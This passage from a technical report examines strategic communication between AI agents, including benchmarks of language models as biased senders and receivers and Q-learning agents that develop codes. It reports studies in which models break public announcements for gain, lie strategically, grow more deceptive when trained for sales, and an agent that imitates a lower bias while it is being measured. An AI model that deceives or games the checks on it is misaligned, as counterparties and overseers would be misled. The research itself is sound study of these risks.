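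The method fails with one sender because a single report can move the "average" across the whole range. The same guarantee would then need noise with a scale of 20,000 servers. No other rule with this guarantee would help, because if every message is almost equally likely whatever the need, the buyer's agent learns almost nothing from it. At γ = 0.05, no message could justify an order more than about 6 servers away from 500. The noisy channel in the server example works differently. It lets each report have a large influence and changes how the buyer's agent interprets silence.

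The senders also have to be independent. If 20 agents coordinate their lies, the bound on their gain becomes e^(20 × 0.05) − 1, or 172 percent, which is too high to limit them. A supplier that runs a thousand copies of one agent counts as one sender.

A more basic objection is that the bound keeps the gain from lying small but gives agents no reason to be honest. If all 1,000 agents want more capacity, each still gains slightly by exaggerating. Agents that pursue every small gain would all report 1,000, and the average would be worthless. The guarantee works only if something else, such as an occasional audit or a mild preference for honesty, outweighs that gain. Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2012 to add a rule, used with a small probability, under which lying leaves an agent clearly worse off. But to write such a rule, the designer has to know enough about the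 agents' goals to tell which outcomes are worse for them.

Michael Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman extended the approach in 2014 to relays that give each agent its own recommendation. An agent's recommendation has to depend on its own report to be useful, so they require only that the recommendations to everyone else barely depend on that report. Under this condition, in large games where no single agent affects the others much, an agent can do little better than report honestly and follow its recommendation.

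### Estimating the bias from message logs

With a single supplier, the buyer might try to work out the bias from past messages. In plain talk with two messages, the dividing line between them is at 500 servers minus twice the bias, so a line at 300 implies a bias of 100.

If the buyer later learns the true needs, it can tell that the line lies between the highest need that the supplier's agent called "low" and the lowest that it called "high". After 12 months, the gap between those two needs is about 150 servers on average, which leaves a range of about 75 for the bias. After 100 reports, the range is about 10. A buyer that orders monthly would need more than eight years to collect 100 reports, but agents that trade every hour would collect them within a week.

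If the buyer doesn't know the true needs, it can only count messages. When needs are evenly spread, the share of "low" reports gives the dividing line, and the buyer can estimate the bias from 100 reports with a standard error of about 23 servers. But the buyer can't tell from the count whether the supplier is more biased or the year is busier, because both reduce the share of "low" reports.

When the bias b is 1/4 or more, plain talk conveys nothing, so no one can tell from the logs whether the bias is 0.3 or 3. The calculation also assumes that the supplier's agent plays the equilibrium strategy. Language models may need a different formula, because in tests they exaggerated more when they were given a larger bias.

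An accurate estimate of the average gap between what the sender and receiver want can still miss the kind of conflict between them. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) studies a sender that wants the action to respond more or less strongly to the state than the receiver does. For example, a supplier that prefers steady orders might want the buyer's order to reflect only 40 percent of each month's deviation from the average need. On average the supplier wants the same order as the buyer, so an estimate of a constant bias would be zero.

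In Munif and colleagues' model, the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance. It reveals everything if it wants the action to reflect more than half of the state's deviation, and nothing if it wants the action to reflect less than half. The steady supplier would therefore reveal nothing. Under the same commitment, a sender with a constant bias of any size would reveal everything.

### Agents that know they are measured

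A supplier's agent that knows the buyer is estimating its bias has a reason to look less biased than it is. Suppose its true bias is 0.45 and the buyer's agent uses the noisy channel with orders of 250 and 583. If the supplier's agent signals every month, its loss is 0.2533. If it imitates a supplier with a bias of 0.25 and stays silent below 167, its loss is 0.2650. If the buyer detects the true bias and stops listening, the supplier's loss is 0.2858.

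Imitation therefore increases the supplier's agent's loss by 0.0117 a month, while being trusted afterwards reduces it by 0.0325 a month compared with being ignored. If the buyer measures for a year and then fixes its orders, the supplier's agent makes up for the year of imitation in less than five months.

With the same numbers, the buyer does better if it never stops measuring the bias. Imitating the lower bias forever is still better for the supplier's agent than being ignored, and while it does, the buyer's loss is 0.0625, below the 0.0825 that the best relay could achieve at the true bias. The buyer doesn't learn the true bias this way, but it doesn't need to. This works only if the threat to stop listening is credible and the supplier's agent doesn't know when the checks will end.

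Evidence from stock analysts fits this pattern. Some analysts work for banks that have underwritten the stock they rate, which gives them a reason to praise it. Hefei Wang finds that these analysts' recommendations differ from those of independent analysts only in the "Strong Buy" category. Their recommendations also perform worse when there is more uncertainty about the stock, as one would expect if biased analysts distort their advice where errors are hardest to blame on them.

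Measurement becomes harder still when the advice affects the data used to judge it. In *Learning About Analysts* (2019), an analyst's recommendations move the prices that traders later use to evaluate the analyst. As a result, an incompetent analyst with a high enough reputation can hide its incompetence for a while. Similarly, a buyer that orders 250 servers and runs out learns that it needed more than 250, but not how many more. The problem is worse if the buyer's only record of real usage comes from the supplier.

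## How language models behave as senders and receivers

The calculations so far assume that the supplier's agent always sends the message that serves it best and that the buyer's agent works out what each message means, but language models may do neither. The most direct evidence on senders comes from the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which language models play the sender in the standard model.

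Hasani Balyani and colleagues first registered a plan to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model read the state to six decimal places, its own bias and its target for the receiver's action, then wrote one short message. Every model faced the same 200 states at five biases from 0 to 0.12, under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. Including follow-up experiments, the study covers 39,569 model calls.

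### The true value plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by splitting the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating how much the messages revealed about which bin the state was in. A score of 0 means they revealed nothing, and 1 means they revealed the bin exactly.

| Bias | Ranges in the best equilibrium | Score in the best equilibrium | Models' average score |
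|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact report | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4 percent of its messages broke the required format. The other models became less informative as bias increased, as the theory predicts, but at every positive bias they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows.

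The models reported single numbers rather than ranges, typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. For example, a supplier's agent that sees a need for 400 servers and prefers an order 100 larger would report 500. Using the payoff prompt or the honesty prompt made almost no difference.

Such a message isn't obviously a lie, because a bare "0.5" could be a false claim about the need or an open request for an order of 500. A receiver that knows the habit can recover the need either way. In the median test at a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss was 0.0163. In the standard model, the sender's loss is b² plus the receiver's loss. Since b² is 0.0144, the receiver's loss is 0.0019, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium. The typical error falls from 188 servers to 43.

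Adding the bias once isn't an equilibrium strategy, but it is the best message for a receiver that takes numbers at face value. The prompts gave the models little reason to expect any other kind of receiver. They left out whether the receiver knew the bias and how likely each state was, whereas the theory assumes that both agents know the bias and the probabilities. So the models may have calculated their messages by reasoning only one step ahead.

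### Ability without inclination

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium when given a hint. They explained in the prompt that the equilibrium divides the scale into ranges and gave the number of ranges, but not the boundaries between them. They then counted how many messages stated a correct range.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning never did. No reasoning model adopted the equilibrium without the hint, even though these models correctly stated what each side wanted in 41 of 45 separate comprehension checks.

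A model that states the right ranges may not have worked them out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models to use two more ranges than the bias permits. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages. GPT-5.5 did this in at most 2 percent of messages and mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may simply produce ranges for whatever number it is given.

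Playing the equilibrium also gave the models no advantage in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the logs what each message meant. A sender that fully reveals what it knows to such a receiver loses only b², while one that reports ranges loses more. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models were able to play the equilibrium but tended not to, and acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do when vague messages benefit the sender.

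The researchers also had to correct a serious error in their scoring program. The original version took the first number in each message and fitted a single line from those numbers to the states. That worked for messages that contained only a number but failed for the hinted messages, which mixed "Interval 7" with "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium ranges to six decimals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program scored it as a sender with two ranges and an information score of 0.170. After the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the figures became six ranges and 0.540. A second error had prevented the program from counting more than two ranges. The percentages of correct ranges don't depend on either version of the program, because they come directly from the text of the messages.

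A buyer's agent could make the same mistake. If it took the first number from "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", it would order 510 servers instead of 625.

The study is a preprint and covers a narrow case. The state is always a number, no feedback or later rounds follow a message, and no message passes through a relay or a noisy channel.

### What happens to the devices

Suppose the supplier's agent always reports the need plus its bias, b. If the buyer's agent knows this, it subtracts the bias and loses nothing. If it orders whatever number it reads, it loses b². At b = 1/10, that is a third of what it would lose with a sender that reports strategically and the best relay.

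Suppose a designer adds noise by having the channel replace one report in ten with a random number that looks like an ordinary report. Because the informed buyer's agent cannot tell which reports are real, it does best to subtract the bias and then move its order a tenth of the way toward 500. Its loss rises from 0 to (1 − 0.9²)/12 = 0.0158, a typical error of 126 servers.

| Receiver's loss | b = 1/10 | b = 1/4 |
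|---|---|---|
| Sender adds its bias, receiver subtracts it | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 10 percent random replacement | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Sender adds its bias, receiver believes the number | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |
| The same, with 10 percent random replacement | 0.0267 | 0.0792 |
| Calculating sender, best plain talk | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Calculating sender, best relay | 0.0300 | 0.0625 |

At b = 1/4, the right noise lowers the loss by 0.0208 if the sender calculates, but raises it by about 0.0158 if the sender just adds its bias. Even if the buyer's agent can tell which kind of sender it faces, the noise lowers the average loss only when the chance that the sender calculates is above roughly 40 percent.

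A relay could do more damage. Under the rule for b = 1/4, any report above 167 servers counts as a high need. A model that adds 250 to every need never reports less than 250, so the relay treats every month as high-need. Its recommendations then carry no information, and a buyer's agent that follows them has a loss of 0.0958, compared with 0.0833 if it ignores them. The truth-telling constraint makes exaggeration unprofitable, but that doesn't deter a sender that exaggerates out of habit. The benchmark doesn't show whether models would also add their bias to a private report. A designer could find out by testing the model on cases where the real need is known.

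If the reports turn out to equal the need plus a constant, the best device is a line of code that subtracts the constant. The supplier's agent might respond by exaggerating more. But if it exaggerates by another 100 servers each month and the buyer's correction is always one month behind, the buyer's loss is 0.01, still well below the 0.0308 of plain talk. The correction would fail if the agent varied its exaggeration unpredictably or switched to vague ranges.

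### Models that break their word

In other experiments, models were much less candid, mostly about what they intended to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models into six standard games with three to five players. The experimenters told each model what it had supposedly announced it would do and what the others had announced, and the model then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, mostly to their own benefit. For most models, the written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make the promises they broke.

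*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, but it did 61.9 percent of the time when one player had to volunteer to bear a cost for the group. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the highest rates, the private plan already included breaking the announcement in more than 90 percent of these cases. The model generates the plan as text too, so the plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

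A false announcement can be harmless. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick agents ordered a different meal from the one they had announced more than 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's agents all ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each. Llama's agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each, just under the 3.00 they would earn if everyone always ordered a cheap meal.

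Repetition often made the agents more honest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2's dishonesty rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent by the ninth round of a game about contributing to a shared pool. But it stayed above 90 percent in the restaurant game and rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent in the volunteering game. A builder therefore can't assume that repeated play will make a model honest without testing it in the particular game.

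The devices in the server example are for reporting facts rather than announcing plans. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) studies a situation closer to reporting facts. It adapts a party game with hidden factions and places a model at the point where the other players demand to know its side. A model that admits to being the hidden leader will probably lose, and nothing enforces the rule against lying. The paper reports that models lie strategically in this situation. In the benchmark, by contrast, a false number gained the sender nothing because the receiver had already learned to correct for it.

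*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies agents that share resources and declare their plans to their neighbors. The declarations helped the group sustain its resources but also let agents mislead one another. The agents hardly ever told the worst kind of lie in the paper's classification, backstabbing.

Training for success can make models less honest. In 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated customers, and a 6 percent gain in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The cheap-talk benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how an agent rewarded for sales would behave. The benchmark's honesty instruction had little effect, but a 2024 study cited in *When Agents Lie* found that letting models deliberate in private increased strategic deception.

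*When Agents Lie* also tested mixed groups. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Agents from different providers may therefore lack a shared code, which agents need even when they have a common goal.

### Models as receivers

The theory also needs a receiver that discounts what a biased sender tells it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. In controlled experiments, they discounted claims from speakers with something to gain roughly as a rational model predicts. They did worse with realistic material such as online advertisements.

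A buyer's agent that reads "0.5, bias 0.1" is in the controlled situation, while one that reads a friendly paragraph about expected growth is closer to the advertisement. This is a reason to make suppliers' agents report in a fixed numerical format, which makes exaggeration easier to correct even though it can't prevent it.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied a harder case in which the adviser's motive is hidden. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security hole. At each step, a second model that knew the right answer gave advice, with instructions either to help or to mislead. The tested model knew only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

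Without advice, the models solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. Good advice raised the overall rate by about 20 percentage points, to 91 percent, while bad advice lowered it by about 41 points. There were only 24 tasks, and results varied widely. With bad advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, but they still followed the bad advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that malicious advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, and those that helpful advisers recommended at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users may have made them too trusting, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

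They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that splits the decision into separate queries. In one query, the model identifies the action the adviser recommends. In another, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's wording, and in a third, it chooses an action without any advice. The program then uses a formula to combine the answers and update an estimate of how helpful the adviser is.

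| Change in tasks solved, in percentage points | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | +18.1 | −15.6 |
| Separate queries | +36.4 | −17.2 |

A receiver therefore loses a lot by distrusting an honest adviser. On these averages, the separate queries help overall only if more than about 32 percent of the advice is malicious, and the warning only if more than about 46 percent is. A supplier that adds 100 servers to every figure is a different problem from a malicious adviser, because its reports are still useful. A receiver that learned to reject them would lose information it could have recovered by subtracting 100.

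Models may also misjudge the sender's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found that models attribute less self-interest and less intent to harm to a whistleblower than people do. The same shortfall appeared in the models' stated ratings and in signals from their internal states, so the stated ratings weren't milder than the internal judgments. A model that judges suppliers as charitably would underestimate their bias, but the result may not carry over to a salesman, because a whistleblower is a sympathetic figure.

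These tests don't measure how well a model interprets silence on a channel that loses one message in ten, or how well it decides whether a relay's recommendation is worth following. People did badly at this kind of inference in the laboratory test of noisy communication. A builder can avoid relying on a model for it by calculating the best order for each possible message in advance and storing the answers in a table.

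### Messages that make play steadier

Messages can affect models even when they convey no private facts. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. In some runs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. In 17 of the 24 combinations of four models and six game descriptions, the average cooperation rate changed significantly more smoothly over the rounds when agents sent messages.

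A larger follow-up, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), covered four games and 19,200 pairs of agents. It measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 percent on average. They made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 comparisons and less steady in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team interaction. With messages, agents also cooperated more and earned more.

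Much of the average drop in switching comes from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they changed their action in more than 90 percent of rounds, mostly by alternating between the two options. Choosing at random would produce a change only half the time. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 and 74 in Granite 3.3, compared with 15 in Gemma 2 and 8 in Falcon 3.

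To test whether message content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions and replaced only the latest message. They then used the model's probabilities for each action to calculate its expected rate of switching. Positive numbers in the table mean steadier play than with no message.

| Reduction in expected switching, in percentage points | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
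| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated filler text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Filler text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

A real message clearly did better than plain filler only in Qwen. In Falcon the two had about the same effect, and in Granite the filler did slightly better. But when the filler appeared as the partner's message, it made all four models less steady, so they responded to what a partner seemed to be saying. The replay captures only the immediate effect of one message. Granite's large overall improvement must come from something else, such as earlier messages or the ones it wrote itself.

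*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar benefit in larger models, including GPT-5. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack each other, and the first attack ended the game. Allowing public messages lowered the share of games that ended in conflict from 65 to 42.5 percent. But almost all the conflicts, with or without messages, began in the first round, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, so the content of the messages can't explain most of the reduction. Being told that they could communicate, or the extra wording in the prompt, seems to have made the agents less likely to attack.

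Restricting messages to a single signal, as the simplest noisy channel does, may make play less steady. Lore and Heydari moved their agents into networks of 50 and limited each message to one word. In three of the 12 combinations of model and network, play became significantly less steady than with no messages, whereas full sentences never had that effect.

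## How agents trained by reward learn to communicate

Unlike language models that read about the game in a prompt, agents that learn only from reward start without a language or habits of using one, so they have to build a code by trial and error. Each agent repeats whatever has brought it reward so far, while the other does the same. They don't compute an equilibrium or need to know the bias.

As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner can treat its partner as part of the environment only while the partner's behavior is fixed. When both agents are learning, each bases its choices on how the other used to behave. The pair could settle into an equilibrium, but the theorems don't prove that they will.

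### One update of Q-learning

The main studies of learning in the standard model use Q-learning. The supplier's agent keeps a table with a row for every need and a column for every message. Each cell, Q(θ, m), holds its current estimate of the reward for sending message m when the need is θ. Each round, the agent sees the need and sends a message, usually one with a high estimate but occasionally a random one. It then receives a reward u and updates one cell:

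new Q(θ, m) = (1 − α) · old Q(θ, m) + α · u.

The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts. The buyer's agent keeps a similar table with a row for every message and a column for every order.

Suppose the buyer needs 400 servers, the supplier's ideal order is 500, and α is 0.1. The supplier's agent sends message "3" and the buyer's agent orders 700. The supplier's agent gets a reward of −(0.7 − 0.5)² = −0.04. If its old estimate was −0.09, the new one is −0.085, and it will send "3" slightly more often when the need is 400. The buyer's agent gets a reward of −(0.7 − 0.4)² = −0.09. If it had expected −0.05 from ordering 700 after "3", its estimate falls to −0.054, and it will place that order slightly less often. Any code between the agents has to form through many thousands of these small adjustments.

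### Two learners in the standard model

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated two such learners. In terms of the server example, the need was 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1,000. The supplier's agent had six messages, and the buyer's agent could order any multiple of 100 up to 1,000. The agents' only memory of earlier rounds was their tables. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

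With only six possible needs, small lies are impossible, so more communication can survive than on a continuous scale. The standard formulas, adapted to six needs, give these equilibria:

| Supplier's bias, in servers | Groups of needs in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Every need reported exactly | 0 |
| 101 to 150 | 0; 200–400; 600–1,000 | 0.0167 |
| 151 to 200 | 0–200; 400–1,000 | 0.0367 |
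| 201 to 300 | 0; 200–1,000 | 0.0667 |
| Above 300 | None (babbling) | 0.1167 |

The learners nearly always settled on an equilibrium, and unless babbling was the only one, they communicated a substantial amount. For biases between 100 and 300, they reached the best or second-best equilibrium. Exact reporting is possible up to a bias of 100, but the learners managed it only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 50, they were already down to the three groups in the table's second row. More exploration during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

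These results held up when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of needs, the number of messages and the shape of the losses. Given nine messages for six needs, the supplier's agent learned to leave the spare ones unused. Worryingly, when low needs were more common than high ones, the buyer's agent ended up worse off than if it had ignored every message, and the supplier's agent better off. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. A builder can check for the problem by comparing the trained buyer's loss with the loss from always placing the same sensible order.

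The training took between about 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds, depending on how long the agents explored. A pair that traded once a month would need more than 16,000 years for even the shortest training, so a builder would have to train them in a simulator. The builder would have to set a reward for the supplier's agent in that simulator, and so would still have to guess the bias.

### Why learning moves away from babbling

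In equilibrium theory, babbling is always possible. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows why a learning sender tends to move away from babbling. In the paper's model, only the sender uses Q-learning. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds with the correct average, though the results also hold if the receiver learns much faster than the sender.

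Suppose the same order is best for both agents and there are 21 possible needs, 50 servers apart. At first the supplier's agent sends every message equally often at every need, so the buyer's agent always orders 500. Then, by chance, the supplier's agent becomes twice as likely to send "7" when the need is 900. The average need after "7" rises to 518, and so does the order. The larger order is slightly better when the need is 900, so the supplier's agent sends "7" more often at that need, which raises the order again. At low needs "7" is now slightly worse than the other messages, so the agent stops using it there, and "7" comes to signal a high need without either agent planning it.

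Not every code short of full honesty unravels like this. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with no bias and little exploration, the codes that learning can settle on are those equilibria that have three properties:

- Each message covers an unbroken range of needs.
- The middle need, 500, has a message of its own. An unused message leads the buyer's agent to order 500, so the supplier's agent learns to send one when the need is 500.
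- Neighboring ranges differ by at most one need in size. Otherwise, an agent at the edge of the larger range would do better by using the smaller range's message.

The least informative code that fits these rules gives 500 and 550 their own messages and groups the higher needs into 600–650, 700–800 and 850–1,000, with the same pattern below 500. Its loss is 0.0018, which corresponds to a typical error of about 42 servers, compared with about 303 under babbling. The lower bound with 21 possible needs is therefore 98 percent of the improvement that exact reporting would bring. The bound approaches 100 percent as the grid becomes finer.

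In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the results ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 percent. Agents that began with exact reporting ended between 98.5 and 99.7 percent, and none remained fully exact. Exploration causes the shortfall because the supplier's agent sometimes sends a random message, and the buyer's agent responds by moving every order slightly toward 500. A supplier's agent that needs an order of 900 gets a little less, so it learns to exaggerate, and the messages for extreme needs merge. If the supplier's agent reduces its exploration very slowly, it nearly always stops merging messages and reaches exact reporting.

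### With a bias, the code keeps changing

The 98 percent guarantee holds only when there is no bias. Calvano and colleagues prove that their learning sender can't settle on any equilibrium when there are 21 needs and the bias is above 25 servers. For example, in the two-message equilibrium at a bias of 100, the buyer's agent orders 150 or 650. Any spare message arrives only when the supplier's agent is experimenting, so it carries no information about the need and the buyer's agent orders 500. A supplier wants exactly 500 when the need is 400, so its agent starts using the spare message in that case. If there are no spare messages because several share one meaning, small differences in how often the supplier's agent uses each one grow until the code changes.

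In simulations at biases of 100 and 200, the agents' behavior cycled. The supplier's agent used one or a few stable messages for high needs. Below a cutoff, it reported the need almost exactly but kept shifting its messages upward. For example, it would begin to use the message for 250 when the need was 200, the buyer's agent would lower the order for that message, and the supplier's agent would switch to another. The message it had used for the lowest needs would then go almost unused, so the buyer's agent would respond to it with an order of 500, and the supplier's agent would start using it for needs near the middle.

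Both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium of plain talk. At a bias of 100, the best relay improves on plain talk by less than 3 percent in the standard model, so constant adjustment could easily help more than a relay. But the finding that both agents did better comes from simulations at two biases and depends on a buyer's agent that always knows the current code. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a buyer's agent that lags behind changes in the code would learn less from the messages, and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

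The learners in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations did settle, probably because their buyer's agent also learned slowly. It learned responses to spare messages that gave the supplier's agent no reason to send them. A buyer's agent that always draws the correct inference can't respond this way, because it has to order 500 after a meaningless message.

The best training schedule also depends on the bias. Reducing experimentation slowly leads to exact reporting when the agents' goals match, but it lowers the supplier's reward when they don't. Calvano and colleagues therefore suggest that a designer who is unsure whether a bias exists may prefer to reduce experimentation faster.

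### Earlier failures to use a channel

Earlier experiments were more discouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent could see only its own values for the items. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted, and both got nothing if they ran out of time. Depending on the setup, they could see each other's proposals, exchange strings of symbols with no built-in meaning, do both or do neither. Proposals were binding on the agent that made them, but the symbols were not.

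Some agents received only their own reward, while others, which Cao and colleagues call prosocial, received the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the average share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned.

| | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

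Self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly took turns claiming everything. Prosocial agents used the symbols to reach almost the best possible division, although they already reached 95 percent without communicating.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and they read Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But in the standard model, diverging interests rule out exact reports while still letting the sender report a range if the bias is below 1/4. Cao and colleagues also suggest that communication may have failed because their agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a misleading message.

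Training difficulties may also have contributed. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that straightforward attempts to teach independent agents to communicate from reward alone work poorly. It adds training objectives that favor a sender whose messages vary with what it sees and a receiver whose actions depend on those messages. The prosocial agents in the negotiation game learned without these objectives, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. But a method that barely works when agents share a strong common interest might well miss the smaller gains available when their interests partly conflict.

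*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) later showed that agents using standard learning algorithms can learn to communicate in a modified sender–receiver game when their interests only partly conflict. They communicate more as their interests become more aligned. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation. A message can change the receiver's action without helping the receiver, as with the losing buyer in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations.

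### Training a relay

A central module can be trained together with the two agents to find a good relay rule, but ordinary training does not ensure that the rule satisfies the truth-telling constraint. For example, a module trained on honest reports will learn to recommend the reported need, and a supplier's agent that later trains on its own reward will learn to inflate its reports.

Training would also tend to remove the randomness that makes a relay useful. At a bias of 250, the best relay answers one high report in ten with an order of 250 instead of 583, the average need after a high report. Each of these replacements adds 0.111 to the expected squared error, so a module rewarded month by month will learn to stop making them. The supplier's agent will then exaggerate more, and the pair will return to babbling. The module has to be scored on the whole rule after the agents have adapted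 to it, not on one recommendation at a time.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a mediator that chooses actions for any agents that agree to let it, rather than passing messages between them. Training the mediator only to maximize total welfare doesn't guarantee that agents will prefer to join, so the paper adds two constraints on the agents' incentives and applies them using Lagrange multipliers (adjustable penalties for violations). The constraints can always be met because the mediator can copy what the agents would have done without it.

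*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) is the nearest work to training a message relay. It turns the search for the best mediator into a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because learning methods for such games are well developed. The approach also covers interactions with many steps, such as sequential auctions. For a single report and a single order, a linear program gives the relay's best rule directly, so a builder can fix that rule and train only the agents.

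### Training with noise or a lottery

Agents need to experience noise during training to learn a code that makes use of it. At a bias of 250, a pair trained over a perfect channel should learn to ignore messages, and losing a tenth of the messages later won't make the rest meaningful.

Removing noise after training can lower the loss at first but raise it later if the agents keep learning, and a test right after the change would miss the later rise. Suppose a pair has learned the best code for a channel that loses one signal in ten, and the builder then repairs the channel. The buyer's loss immediately falls from 0.0625 to 0.0532 because no signals go missing. If the agents keep learning, the buyer's agent soon learns that silence now always means a low need and cuts the order after silence from 250 to 83, which lowers the loss to 0.0486. But the supplier's agent responds by staying silent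 less often, and as the two continue to adjust, the loss rises to 0.0642, then 0.0733, and eventually to the babbling level of 0.0833.

The noise also has to affect whole messages, because agents can learn by trial and error to add redundancy. In the experiment by Vital and colleagues, the sender learned to do this even though it saw only whether the pair had succeeded, not whether the channel had altered its message.

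Random experimentation adds its own noise, because the supplier's agent sometimes signals when the need is low and stays silent when it is high. The builder should finish training with experimentation turned off. Otherwise, the buyer's agent will have learned to read a noisier channel than the one it will use.

Designers should build the lottery in a staged dialogue into the protocol rather than have the agents learn it. If one agent picks its number at random, every number earns the other agent the same average reward, so training gives that other agent no reason to keep picking at random. After a "high" report at a bias of 100, continuing the dialogue suits the buyer's agent every time and the supplier's agent in three quarters of cases. Two learners could easily drift toward fixed numbers that always continue the dialogue, and the supplier's agent would then stop giving an honest first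 answer.

No known experiment trains agents with partly opposed rewards through a message relay or a deliberately noisy channel, although one may exist. In Condorelli and Furlan's game with six needs, babbling is the only equilibrium without noise at a bias of 350. If the supplier's agent has a single signal and the channel loses it one time in ten, there is also an equilibrium in which that agent stays silent only when the need is zero. The buyer's agent orders 200 after silence and 600 after a signal, and the buyer's loss falls from 0.1167 to 0.0867. Adding the faulty channel to the simulation would take a few lines of code and would show whether Q-learners find this equilibrium.

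### When one agent is retrained

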